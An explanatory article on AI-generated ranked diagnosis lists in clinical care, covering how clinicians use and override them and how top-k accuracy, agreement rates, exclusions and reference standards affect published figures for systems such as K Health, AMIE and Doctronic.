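# Ranked diagnosis lists from AI: how clinicians use and override them, and what accuracy figures say about safety

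## What a ranked diagnosis list is and how it reaches the clinician

A ranked diagnosis list is a short, software-generated list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, usually ordered from most to least likely. Clinicians have always made such lists themselves and call them differential diagnoses. For a cough, the differential might include a cold, bronchitis, pneumonia, asthma and acid reflux, and the clinician asks questions and orders tests until one remains. Programs that do part of this work date from the 1970s, when a group at the University of Pittsburgh began building INTERNIST-1. Current products often show at most five conditions and leave the decision to the clinician.

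### From the first question to the recorded diagnosis

A 58-year-old woman who has coughed for nine days might open the app of a virtual clinic. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Virtual Primary Care* (Zeltzer, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) and *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) describe the process used by one such company, K Health. She would type in her cough, give her age and sex, and answer about 25 questions from an automated chat in about five minutes. Rough provisional predictions guide which questions the chat asks, so a ranking begins to form before the interview ends.

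The app first shows the patient a list of possible conditions, and she then decides whether to see a clinician. Of the roughly 587,000 people who started the chat in the four months the 2023 paper covers, about one in five completed a visit.

If the patient goes on to a visit, the clinician opens her record at the start and finds a summary of the chat with up to five diagnoses (the median was two). They talk by text or video, and the clinician records a diagnosis as a standard code. Researchers later compare that code with the list.

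At Cedars-Sinai Connect, the clinic in the 2025 paper, the software also drew on the patient's hospital record and proposed prescriptions, tests and referrals. In the summer of 2024, physicians there had to scroll down to see any of its output, and Zeltzer and colleagues could not tell which physicians had done so. In 133 of 639 visits with complete records, the estimated probability that the patient needed the emergency department fell in a middle range, so the software withheld everything except a suggestion to consider sending the patient there.

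The list is also made before the clinician and patient talk. If the woman mentions on video that her calf has been swollen since a long flight, the clinician has information that the ranking doesn't reflect.

### What the order means

If pneumonia is third on the list, most readers will assume it is the third most likely diagnosis, and they will read any percentage beside it as a probability. Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the diagnoses prove right. For example, about 30 in 100 of all the diagnoses that the software marks 30% should be correct. Whether the ranking is based on calibrated probabilities depends on how the software produced it.

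The oldest method is a scored knowledge base. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes how the scoring works. Each disease has a profile of findings, and each finding has an evoking strength (how strongly it points to the disease) and a frequency (how often patients with the disease have it). Every finding also has an import (how much it needs explaining in any patient). The program converts these grades into points. For alcoholic hepatitis, recent drinking adds 10 points, a history of alcoholism 10, spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin 10 and jaundice 4, for a total of 34. Most patients with the disease have a fever, so its absence subtracts 15. A cough, which the profile does not explain, would subtract another 10 if its import were 3 on the five-point scale, leaving 9 points. The program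 then ranks the disease among its rivals.

Those 9 points mean only that alcoholic hepatitis ranks above a disease with 5. Miller and colleagues called their numbers "judgmental" because the medical literature seldom held measured ones. In *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2010), Miller later likened evoking strength to predictive value, the share of patients with a finding who have the disease. This was only an analogy, since Heckerman and Miller, in *Towards a Better Understanding of the INTERNIST-1 Knowledge Base*, had to devise an experiment to test whether evoking strengths had any probabilistic meaning.

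QMR, the desktop successor to INTERNIST-1, kept its knowledge base and produced very long lists. Given four findings (fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and anaemia), it ranked 135 possible diagnoses, with an infection of the heart lining at the top. Iliad, a program of the same generation, also ranked its output, according to *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994), which tested it alongside QMR and DXplain.

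DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital (MGH) first released in 1986 and still licenses, comes closer to probability. According to MGH Laboratory of Computer Science's *Using decision support to help explain clinical manifestations of disease*, it applies a modified Bayesian logic, meaning roughly that it weighs how common a disease is together with the findings. But it uses only four grades of commonness, from very common to very rare. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) call its algorithms "quasiprobabilistic" and explain that it puts common diseases ahead of rare ones when the findings are vague. Edward Hoffer, one of its designers, told Proto (2015) that in a close call the more life-threatening disease goes first. DXplain's order therefore deliberately reflects danger as well as likelihood. That may well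 be good medicine, but a clinician who assumes the second disease on the list is the second most likely will sometimes be wrong.

The K Health lists come from classifiers, which learn from past cases to put a new case into a category. *A patient like me* (Koren, Souroujon and colleagues, 2019) describes the early ones. The company extracted symptoms from the visit notes of Maccabi, a large Israeli health fund, and trained yes-or-no classifiers on those symptoms and the patients' age, sex and medical history. The output for a new patient represents the diagnoses that Maccabi physicians would have given to similar patients. The top diagnosis is therefore the one those doctors gave most often. If they tended to write "bronchitis" for early pneumonia, the classifier learned that too, and checking its calibration against the same doctors' labels would not reveal the error.

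Ranking the outputs of separate classifiers also assumes that a score of 0.3 for asthma means the same as 0.3 for pneumonia. The 2023 model covered 156 conditions, so no other disease could appear on its list. The 2025 version uses calibrated confidence to decide when to withhold advice, which is different from showing a reliable score for each diagnosis.

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes its list as text. In March 2024 Feldman and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 to act as the discussant at a hospital conference and name at least 25 diagnoses "in rank order from most likely to least likely". Such a request does not make the model calculate a likelihood for each disease, and the model can give a different list for the same case the next time. Newer models have replaced both, but they still write lists on request in this way.

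Researchers have tried several ways to get a usable number out of these models. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (September 2026) adds up the log-probabilities that a model assigns to the words of each candidate diagnosis and normalizes the results. This shows which candidate the model scores highest, but according to the study, even a large lead over the runner-up does not establish that the diagnosis is correct. Another way is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. But according to *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025), a model can be consistent and systematically wrong if every run has the same slant in the prompt or lacks the same piece of evidence.

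In *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026) took diagnosis lists that models from 2023 had written for 392 published cases, and had another model score how predictable each diagnosis was as a continuation of the case description. A randomly chosen correct diagnosis scored better than a randomly chosen wrong one about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. The score did not reliably rank the correct diagnosis above the strongest wrong one, which it would need to do to put the correct diagnosis first on a list.

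The percentages that language models attach to their own lists have also been unreliable. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a system for clinics with few resources whose stated confidence differed from the share of correct answers by an average of more than 27 percentage points (an expected calibration error of 0.275). Calibration was weakest for the critical conditions. The developers responded by making rank order and a severity label the main signals, but they kept a proportional bar beside each diagnosis, from which a hurried clinician can still read the model's confidence. *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, requires each model to divide 100% among four diagnoses. Some models included a plausible diagnosis but distributed their confidence poorly over the alternatives.

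The safest way to read any of these lists is only as a ranking. A developer who adds percentages should be able to provide a calibration check on patients like the clinic's own.

### One list, five endings

In this example, the coughing woman's list is common cold, acute bronchitis, pneumonia, asthma and acid reflux, in that order. Five visits that begin with this list might end in the following ways.

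| Visit | True diagnosis | Clinician records | On the list? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Yes | None |
| 2 | Pneumonia | Acute bronchitis | Yes | Omission and commission |
| 3 | Pneumonia | Heart failure | No | Omission |
| 4 | Heart failure | Acute bronchitis | Yes | Commission |
| 5 | Heart failure | Heart failure | No | None |

Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the true diagnosis is among the first k items on the list. It does not measure what the clinician did. Pneumonia, listed third, counts as a miss for top-1 accuracy but a hit for top-3 and top-5. Heart failure is not among the first five items, so it counts as a miss for all three. Across these visits, top-1 accuracy is zero and top-3 accuracy is 60%.

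Agreement is the share of cases in which the clinician's recorded diagnosis is on the list. It is also 60% here, but from a different set of visits (1, 2 and 4), and the clinician was right in only one of them. K Health's agreement figure for patients with a cough was 82.1%. Those clinicians could see the list before they decided, so the 2026 review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* treats the service's overall figure as concordance rather than unbiased accuracy.

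An override is a final diagnosis that is not on the list. Visits 3 and 5 are overrides; one was a mistake, and the other corrected an error in the list. Some researchers count any final diagnosis other than the first item as an override. All five visits would then qualify, because a cold was listed first and no clinician recorded one.

An omission error is failing to adopt a correct diagnosis that was on the list, and a commission error is adopting a wrong one from it. Visit 2 is both, so a study that adds the two rates together counts that mistake twice. The record also can't show whether the clinician took bronchitis from the list or thought of it unaided. In the randomized trial reported in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 70.2% of the diagnoses from physicians who saw the software's list matched it, compared with 55.1% from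 physicians who had not seen it. The list can therefore account for only the 15-point difference.

Anchoring, which means staying too close to the first diagnosis seen or thought of, comes in two forms that call for opposite remedies. In the first, a clinician anchors on her own idea. Those Nerdy Girls' *What is a differential diagnosis?* gives the example of a clinician who settles on an explanation for a headache without learning that it wakes the patient from sleep and is followed by vomiting, which are warning signs of a brain tumour. An early list helps here because it shows her alternatives before she becomes committed to her idea. But a confident clinician may see little reason to read down the list, and doctors can be confident even when they are usually wrong. Hoffer cited a 2013 experiment in which doctors got about 6% of difficult cases right and still rated their confidence at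 6.4 out of 10.

The other clinician anchors on the list. If he reads "common cold" before the patient has spoken, he interprets every answer as a symptom of a cold. He should see the list only after writing down his own differential. The trial in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* followed that order, with every clinician giving an unassisted differential before using the language model or a search engine. A report that clinicians "anchored" is therefore of little use to a designer unless it includes what they anchored on.

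Automation bias means accepting a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs, whether or not that output is correct. For example, a clinician might read "pneumonia" and prescribe an antibiotic without asking about breathlessness or arranging an examination.

A dangerous diagnosis is one that causes serious harm if the clinician misses it, however unlikely it is. Medical students learn lists of "can't miss" diagnoses for this reason. For the woman with the swollen calf, the dangerous diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. A list that ranks only by likelihood and stops at five items may leave it out, and that omission lowers top-5 accuracy no more than a missed case of reflux does. Kahun, a newer knowledge-base product for clinicians, ranks by likelihood but adds suggestions for ruling out life-threatening conditions, according to *Assessing the Performance of a New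 Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Support Tool*.

### Where clinicians meet these lists in 2026

In the United States, 17% of physicians use AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, according to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). The association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and early February, and 1,342 answered this question. The survey's headline figure of 81% covers any awareness or use of AI. It combines the 72% who had at least one AI application in their practice with the 9% who were unsure which ones their practice offered. Most of the use is clerical or bibliographic, and summarizing research and standards of care is the most common, at 39%.

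The number of physicians who see a ranked list is unknown. The survey did not count lists separately from other kinds of assistive diagnosis, and a doctor may also get a differential when asking a chatbot for something else, such as a summary of the research on chronic cough.

The products differ mainly in who enters the information needed to produce the list. In telehealth intake, the patient types it in, and the clinician finds the list in the record system. DXplain requires a clinician to look up each finding in a controlled vocabulary, although Feldman and colleagues have begun to use a language model to extract the findings from notes. With a general chatbot, the clinician describes the case in ordinary language. DxGPT, a dedicated tool that works in much the same way, returns five ranked diagnoses with reasons. Madrid's public health service began piloting it in primary care centres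 in 2023, according to *DxGPT review 2025*, a post on the company blog of iatroX. Patients can also use symptom checkers themselves, so some will bring a ranked list to the appointment. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers*, by Hammoud, Douglas and colleagues, quotes a count of more than 15 million people using these tools each month.

Ranked diagnosis lists have most recently appeared in note-taking tools. This software listens to the consultation and drafts the record, so it already has the information it needs to propose diagnoses. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant of this type, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. The list changed on the screen as doctor and patient talked, and the doctor could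 use, ignore or override it. Such a list stays more current than one made at intake, but the doctor has no chance to form a view without the software's influence.

Anyone judging one of these products needs to know whether the list is right, what the clinician does with it, and what then happens to the patient. Each question needs its own evidence. A hospital can check the list against stored cases without involving clinicians. To learn what clinicians do with it, researchers have to show them both correct and incorrect lists and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who saw no list. Finding out what happens afterward requires following real patients long enough for someone whose pneumonia was misdiagnosed as bronchitis to come back.

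## Reading a top-five accuracy figure

The largest published test of lists of up to five diagnoses appears to be K Health's. Zeltzer and colleagues compared the list with the clinician's recorded diagnosis for 102,059 visits to the company's virtual clinic between October 2022 and January 2023. The recorded diagnosis was somewhere on the list in 84.2% of visits and first in 60.9%.

These are agreement rates, because the 133 clinicians could see the list. The rates did not vary significantly with a clinician's time on the platform, which Zeltzer and colleagues take as a sign that clinicians did not rely on the software too much. This is weak evidence, because new and experienced users may have relied on it equally.

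K Health funded the study. Seven of the eight authors had worked or consulted for the company and held its stock or options. The eighth author's institution, the Mayo Clinic, had received consulting fees from K Health. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mayo study* credited Mayo in its headline and called AI "on par with physicians", which an agreement rate can't show. To their credit, the authors printed enough detail for a reader to recompute the study's main figure in several ways, and the results differ a good deal.

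### Three ways to count a match

Zeltzer and colleagues measured agreement in three ways, and the results for a single diagnosis can differ widely, as they do for dental infection. The names in the left-hand column are only labels for convenience.

| Measure | Visits counted | Share in which | Dental infection | All visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-list rate | Clinician recorded the diagnosis | It was anywhere on the list | 89.8% | 84.2% |
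| First-place rate | Clinician recorded the diagnosis | It was the first item | 82.5% | 60.9% |
| Confirmation rate | Software put the diagnosis first | The clinician recorded it | 98.9% | 60.9% |

Clinicians recorded a dental infection in 7,399 visits. The software's list omitted it in about 750 of those visits and ranked it below first in some 540 more. But when the software ranked dental infection first, which it did roughly 6,170 times, clinicians recorded something else fewer than 70 times.

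Upper respiratory infection, the group that includes the common cold, has the opposite imbalance. It headed about 19,800 lists, but clinicians recorded it 17,614 times, so its first-place rate (62.4%) is higher than its confirmation rate (55.4%). Across all visits the two rates must be equal, because each visit has one first item and one recorded diagnosis.

A vendor could truthfully advertise the 98.9% figure. It is useful to a clinician who sees "dental infection" at the top of the list and wants to know how often colleagues accepted it. Anyone worried about missed diagnoses needs the on-list rate.

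### The visits that were left out

The clinic completed 117,795 visits in those four months. Zeltzer and colleagues left out 9,946 in which the clinician entered a non-specific code (such as "bacterial infection, unspecified"), a symptom or an administrative task such as a repeat prescription. They then dropped another 5,790 in which the clinician recorded more than one diagnosis.

Both exclusions are defensible. A repeat prescription gives the list nothing to match, and with two recorded diagnoses it is unclear what a match would be. But a clinician who can't work out what is wrong may also enter a symptom code, and a good list might have helped most in those visits. Symptom codes are common in online visits. In *Antibiotic Prescription Rates After eVisits Versus Office Visits in Primary Care*, an observational study from 2021, physicians recorded non-specific or symptom-based diagnoses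 in 25.3% of online visits and 14.2% of office visits.

For completed visits, top-five accuracy could be anywhere from 73.0%, if every excluded visit was a mismatch (85,976 matches in 117,795 visits), to 86.3%, if every one was a match. The true figure is probably well above 73.0%, since many patients with two recorded diagnoses must have had at least one of them on the list. The accuracy of the lists is unknown for the roughly 370,000 other people who finished the chat but never completed a visit.

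Other studies have left out cases in ways that favour the software. A 2025 study by Zeltzer and colleagues at Cedars-Sinai included only visits for symptoms on which the software had already shown high accuracy. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), which compares ten models on hospital patients, includes a separate analysis of the 195 cases for which every model returned a diagnosis. The other cases all had more than 100 images, so the results for the 195 leave out the patients with the most scans.

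### Easy cases and hard ones

A fifth of K Health's visits (20,469) ended with a diagnosis of bladder infection, which was on the list 98.9% of the time. A patient's report that it burns when she urinates already strongly suggests that diagnosis. Without those visits, the share of recorded diagnoses on the list falls from 84.2% to about 80.6%, and the share in first place from 60.9% to about 52%. If visits for upper respiratory infection are also excluded, the share on the list falls to about 76%.

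Acute bronchitis (41.7%), asthma (32.9%) and unspecified abdominal pain (20.8%) were among the diagnoses least often on the list, though the last reads more like a symptom than a diagnosis. The 82.1% agreement rate for cough is not much help for the woman with the cough, because the list almost certainly included her clinician's diagnosis if it was an upper respiratory infection but probably didn't if it was asthma. She is also 58, while half of K Health's patients were between 28 and 43.

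The abstract reports agreement of at least 95% for 35 diagnoses, which covered 47% of visits, and at least 90% for 57 diagnoses, which covered 69%. Even if each of those diagnoses only just reached its threshold, agreement for the remaining 31% of visits can't have averaged more than about 64%.

These percentages are easy to mix up. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* mistakenly gives the 95% as the share of encounters that the 35 diagnoses covered, which was less than half. It also attributes the agreement to reviewers, but the treating clinicians were the ones who agreed.

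A clinic deciding whether to buy such a product will learn more from the results by symptom than from the results by diagnosis, because it knows the symptom before anyone has seen a list. K Health's on-list rate was 98.0% for eye discharge, 95.9% for burning urination, 49.3% for rash and 21.0% for mouth sores. To estimate its own overall rate, the clinic can multiply each rate by the share of its patients with that symptom and add up the results. If half its patients came with a cough and half with a rash, it should expect an on-list rate of about 66%, assuming the software does as well there as it did at K Health.

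### What a longer list buys

The simplest way to raise a top-k figure is to lengthen the list. Let p₁ be the share of cases in which the true diagnosis is first, p₂ the share in which it is second, and so on. Top-k accuracy is then

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ.

No share can be negative, so the total never falls as k grows, even when the added items are little better than guesses.

If every K Health patient had been given the same list of the clinic's five most common diagnoses, the list would have included the recorded diagnosis in 59.1% of visits. Those five are bladder infection, upper respiratory infection, acute sinusitis, dental infection and vaginal yeast infection, and the first alone would have matched 20.1% of visits. K Health's software clearly does better, with a top-five accuracy of 84.2%, but it is more useful to compare that figure with 59.1% than with zero.

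The hospital study *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect with a real system. Between April and November 2025, a Google chatbot called AMIE, running on Gemini 2.5 models, interviewed patients before urgent-care appointments in Boston. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent-care visits in that period. For 98 patients, the researchers compared AMIE's ranked list with the diagnosis that a panel of internists drew from the patient's chart eight weeks later.

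| Items counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients matched | 55 | 68 | 73 | 78 | 83 | 85 | 88 | 88 |
| Top-k accuracy | 56.1% | 69.4% | 74.5% | 79.6% | 84.7% | 86.7% | 89.8% | 89.8% |

The abstract's main figure, 90%, is the top-seven result. A stricter author could have led with 56% for exactly the same lists.

K Health's lists were much shorter, averaging 2.5 diagnoses, so "top-five accuracy" is a loose name for what the study measured. AMIE reached about the same percentage with five-item lists. This doesn't show that K Health's older software is better, because the patients were different and a diagnosis the clinician made with the list in view is probably easier to match. But the shorter lists gave clinicians less to read. An average K Health list contained between one and two diagnoses that the clinician did not record, while a five-item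 AMIE list contained at least four wrong ones.

List length can also bias comparisons between software and doctors. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, which tested AMIE on 159 simulated scenarios, the software gave ten diagnoses per case, while the primary care doctors gave 5.36 on average and sometimes only three. A doctor who lists three diagnoses can't score in positions four to ten. AMIE was also more accurate on the first diagnosis alone, where length gives no advantage, so its lead was real, but the top-ten comparison was not a fair measure of its size. In the Boston study, Brodeur and colleagues cut the software's and doctors' lists to the same length, and evaluators who didn't know who had produced each list found no significant difference in quality.

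Mean reciprocal rank, one of the measures in *RareLens* (2026), is harder to inflate by lengthening the list. A case scores 1 if the true diagnosis is first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, or 0 if it is missing. The measure is the average score over all cases. Going from five items to seven adds five percentage points to AMIE's top-k accuracy but less than 0.01 to its mean reciprocal rank.

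### Gaps between groups of patients

K Health's on-list rate was 9.2 percentage points lower for men than for women, and about 3 points lower for Black and Hispanic patients than for white patients. Differences by age were a point or less. After Zeltzer and colleagues adjusted for demographic characteristics and the clinician's recorded diagnosis, the gap between men and women disappeared. The gaps for Black and Hispanic patients shrank to about one point but remained statistically significant.

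The adjustment compares men and women who received the same diagnosis. Women have far more bladder infections and all of the vaginal yeast infections, and the software does well on both, so much of the raw gap probably reflects the different conditions each group had. Adjusting makes sense if the question is whether the software handles a man's sinusitis as well as a woman's. But a man using the service is still more likely than a woman to get a list that omits his recorded diagnosis.

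A more serious problem is that the clinician chose the diagnosis after seeing the list, so the list may have influenced the diagnosis used in the adjustment. Suppose that 100 white and 100 Black patients all have gallstones. The software lists gallstones for 90 of the white patients and 70 of the Black patients, and their clinicians record that diagnosis. The clinicians of the other 40 patients get no useful suggestion and record "unspecified abdominal pain", which is not on the list either.

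Before adjustment, agreement is 90% for white patients and 70% for Black patients. Adjusting for the recorded diagnosis reduces the gap to zero, even though the software missed three times as many Black patients as white patients. The gap disappears because agreement is 100% in both groups among patients with recorded gallstones and 0% in both among those with recorded abdominal pain.

The study doesn't show that this happened at K Health, but the adjusted figures can't rule it out. Adjusting for the presenting symptom and the medical history would be safer, because the patient supplies both before the list exists.

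Another test does not use the clinician's diagnosis. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment with 50 vignettes that compared language models' top-five lists for a male and a female version of the same patient. The overlap score was the number of diagnoses on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists of five that share four diagnoses score 0.67. A Claude model averaged 0.73 and DeepSeek Chat 0.74. Some differences between the lists may be medically appropriate, since many diseases are more common in one sex. Others may be the usual variation between runs, so a buyer who tries this test should run each version several times before comparing the two.

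### What newer systems report

K Health has since retrained its 2022 classifiers. The figures reported for newer systems are in the same general range, but they seldom measure quite the same thing.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash with Fitbit app users from June 2025 to April 2026. Its top-five accuracy was 77.7%, and 72.6% in a separate sample from a general consumer panel. Although 13,917 people completed a conversation, only 1,228 could be linked to a usable diagnosis from their own clinician, and a panel of physicians reviewed 517. The researchers also used a language model to filter out conversations that contained too little information to assess, but a clinic's intake software can't exclude patients this way.

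The rule for what counts as a match can affect an accuracy figure as much as the model does. According to the medical reference service epocrates, OpenAI's o1 put the correct diagnosis first in 52% of 143 difficult published hospital cases and somewhere on its list in 78.3%. Counting near misses raised the latter figure to 97.9%. Brodeur and colleagues also counted suggestions that were "very close, but not exact". Eight of AMIE's 88 matches were of that kind, and excluding them would lower its figure from 89.8% to 81.6%.

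In a vendor's study of its own product, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested Doctorina, which is made for patients, on 150 invented primary-care cases in Polish. Doctorina's first diagnosis was right in 82.0% of cases, compared with 78.7% for Kimi K3, 74.0% for Claude Opus 5, 70.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 66.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 57.0% for eight physicians. The paper also gives 97.3% for Doctorina, which is the share of cases in which its main diagnosis matched either the reference diagnosis or one of the alternatives in the answer key. This looks like a top-five figure, but it still counts only one diagnosis per case and accepts more answers as correct.

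The study ran Doctorina twice on the same 150 cases, which few studies do. The totals were similar, but in 22 cases the first diagnosis was right in one run and wrong in the other.

Top-five accuracy also depends on how much information the system has. RareDiagnosis, the diagnostic part of *RareLens*, listed the correct rare disease among its first five diagnoses in 79.6% of cases at the first visit and 96.1% at follow-up, once it had laboratory and imaging results. The first-visit figure is the relevant one for a list that a clinician sees at intake.

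| System and cases | Result | Taken as the true diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| K Health, 102,059 virtual visits, 2022–2023 | 60.9% first, 84.2% on a list of up to five | The clinician's own, after seeing the list |
| AMIE, 98 urgent-care patients, 2025 | 56.1% first, 84.7% in the first five | Chart review after eight weeks |
| SymptomAI, 1,228 Fitbit users, 2025–2026 | 77.7% in the first five | What users said their clinician had diagnosed |
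| Doctorina, 150 invented cases, 2026 | 82.0% first | An answer key written for the study |

No two rows use the same kind of true diagnosis, so readers can't use the percentages to rank the systems. A system that scores well at naming a single diagnosis may still produce a poor list. Mass General Brigham reports that, in a study by its researchers, all 21 language models could reach the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time under some conditions but often failed to produce a usable differential.

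### Questions to ask about any top-k claim

1. How many patients started, and how many are in the denominator? Recompute the figure with every excluded case as a miss.
2. How long were the lists? Ask for the average length and for the accuracy at every length from one item upward.
3. What would a fixed card with the most common diagnoses have scored on the same patients?
4. What are the results for each presenting symptom? Weight them by the clinic's own patients.
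5. Which conditions can the software list at all? Cedars-Sinai's *Tool Mechanism & Limitations* includes such an inventory for its K Health tool. Check it for the dangerous diagnoses, and ask for the on-list rate and number of cases for each. If K Health's lists had missed 100 additional pulmonary embolisms, its headline figure would have dropped by only a tenth of a percentage point.
6. Did near misses count as matches? Ask for the exact matches alone.
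7. Did the software have test results that it won't have at the clinic?
8. How large were the gaps between groups of patients before any adjustment, and did the authors adjust only for facts known before the list appeared?
9. How many cases changed when someone ran the same software again?
10. Who decided what the true diagnosis was, had that person seen the list, and who paid for the study?

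## Choosing what to compare the list with

To calculate accuracy, researchers have to compare the list with a diagnosis they treat as true, called the reference standard. For the woman with the cough, it could be the diagnosis her clinician recorded, the one three other doctors reach from her file, the one in her chart two months later, or what a chest X-ray shows. If the clinician wrote "bronchitis" and the X-ray shows pneumonia, whether a list with only one of the two counts as correct depends on which standard the researchers use.

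| Reference standard | Cost | Independence from the list | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating clinician's diagnosis | Almost nothing, because it is already in the record | Poor if the clinician saw the list | Every mistake the clinician made |
| Blinded panel | Several clinicians' time for each case | Good, provided the panel has more to go on than the software's own interview | Anything missing from the file |
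| Later chart review | Weeks of waiting, then reviewers' time | Partial, because the treating clinician wrote much of the chart | Patients who recover untested or go elsewhere |
| Definitive test or autopsy | High, and some tests carry risks | High, if patients get the test whatever the list contains | Patients whom nobody tests, and conditions that have no such test |

The standard that takes the least work to apply allows the largest studies. K Health could use the treating clinician's diagnosis for 102,059 visits, but its panel reviewed only 220 of them. The Boston study of AMIE, which used chart review, covered 98 patients.

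### When the clinician has seen the list

Incorporation bias arises when a test's result helps determine the reference standard used to judge it. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, warn that any study using the treating physician's final diagnosis as the reference standard is open to this bias, because the physician probably used the test to reach that diagnosis. Such a study measures how well the test predicts what the doctor will write down. They had single tests such as scans in mind, but a diagnosis list shown to the clinician raises the same problem.

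Sometimes researchers have no better option. *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (2008) discusses a study of imaging for faulty shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The study counted a shunt as faulty if the neurosurgeon decided to operate, and the neurosurgeon had undoubtedly seen the images. The article calls this definition "probably reasonable" because no other standard was generally accepted. Developers of diagnosis lists have less excuse, since they can hide the list from some clinicians and see what those clinicians record.

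The size of the bias depends on how often clinicians change their minds. Let A be the agreement there would have been if clinicians had not seen the list. The remaining visits, 1 − A, are would-be disagreements. If clinicians switch to a listed diagnosis in a share s of those, then

observed agreement = A + (1 − A)s.

Suppose A is 75% and s is 40%. Clinicians would have disagreed with the list in 25% of visits, and they switch in 40% of those, which adds 10 percentage points. Observed agreement is 85%, although the software is exactly the same. (The formula assumes that nobody abandons a diagnosis because it is on the list. If a few clinicians do, the increase is smaller.)

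Those 10 points could come from patients whose clinicians switched to a correct diagnosis because of the list, or to a wrong one, and the agreement rate is the same either way. A also can't be treated as the list's true accuracy, because if every switch was to a correct diagnosis, the true figure is closer to 85% than to 75%.

A buyer can rearrange the formula to find unassisted agreement, which is (observed − s) / (1 − s). K Health's 84.2% would correspond to unassisted agreement of about 80% if s were 20%, 74% if s were 40% and 61% if s were 60%. A buyer can't calculate s from Zeltzer and colleagues' data, because their study had no comparison group of clinicians who worked without the list, a limitation they acknowledge.

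In the randomized trial, seeing the list raised the share of matching diagnoses from 55.1% to 70.2%, which gives a rough value for s of about 34%. If s were the same at K Health, unassisted agreement there would be about 76%. The trial tested a different product on different cases, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that an s of 40% is plausible.

Keeping the list from the clinician removes most of the incorporation bias. In the SymptomAI study, Breda and colleagues did not share the software's diagnoses with participants' own clinicians, but participants saw them and some may have repeated them at the appointment. Participants also reported their diagnoses themselves, straight after the chat or two weeks later, so the study reduced incorporation bias but introduced errors of memory and understanding. Its top-five accuracy was lower than K Health's, but the patients and software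 also differed, so the gap is not an estimate of the incorporation bias.

### Doctronic's 500 visits

The telehealth company Doctronic uses a system of more than 100 language-model agents to interview patients by text and write clinical notes with at least four ranked diagnoses. In *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues (2025) compared these notes with clinicians' notes for 500 consecutive urgent-care visits in the first week of March 2025. The first diagnoses matched in 81.0% of visits (405), and at least one of Doctronic's top four matched the clinician's diagnosis in 95.4% (477).

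The clinicians received Doctronic's note before they met the patient by video. They could ignore it, but the sample notes in the paper suggest that some relied on it. Several clinicians wrote "See intake" where the patient's history would normally go, and one plan begins "Reviewed plan of care from intake with patient".

OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023, decided which diagnoses matched. Under its generous instructions, a diagnosis matched a more specific form of itself, an overlapping condition in the same part of the body, or one of its complications. One example given to GPT-4 pairs "leg swelling" with "deep vein thrombosis", a clot that can break off and block an artery in the lung. If a clinician had written "leg swelling" for the coughing woman with the swollen calf and sent her home, that diagnosis would have counted as agreeing with a list that warned of a clot.

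In another sample case, a 42-year-old woman had pain in her left side a week after finishing antibiotics for a urinary infection. Doctronic listed kidney stones first and a kidney infection second. The clinician recorded "flank pain", suggested ibuprofen and told her to watch for fever and blood in the urine. Under the rule, GPT-4 counted this as a match within the top four, even though the clinician had named no diagnosis. The study had no follow-up, so it can't show whether her kidney was infected.

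A physician then reviewed 97 visits in which GPT-4 had found no match between the first diagnoses (an agreement rate of 81.0% would leave 95). The physician preferred Doctronic's note in 35 and the clinician's in 9, could not decide in 17, and judged the two diagnoses to be the same in 36. Counting those 36 as matches would raise first-diagnosis agreement to about 88%.

The physician reviewed only the mismatches, so the review could only raise agreement. It did not check the other 400 or so for false matches, although people had compared randomly selected pairs of notes while the team was developing GPT-4's instructions. The physician also knew which notes were Doctronic's. Hayat and colleagues had meant to conceal this, but the software's notes were recognizable within a few pairs.

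The reviewer also did not always give the clinician credit for learning more. In one visit, Doctronic listed a viral sore throat first and strep throat third. The clinician learned that the patient's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep, noted tender, swollen glands and tonsils, and recorded strep as the diagnosis. The physician reviewer rated neither note as better.

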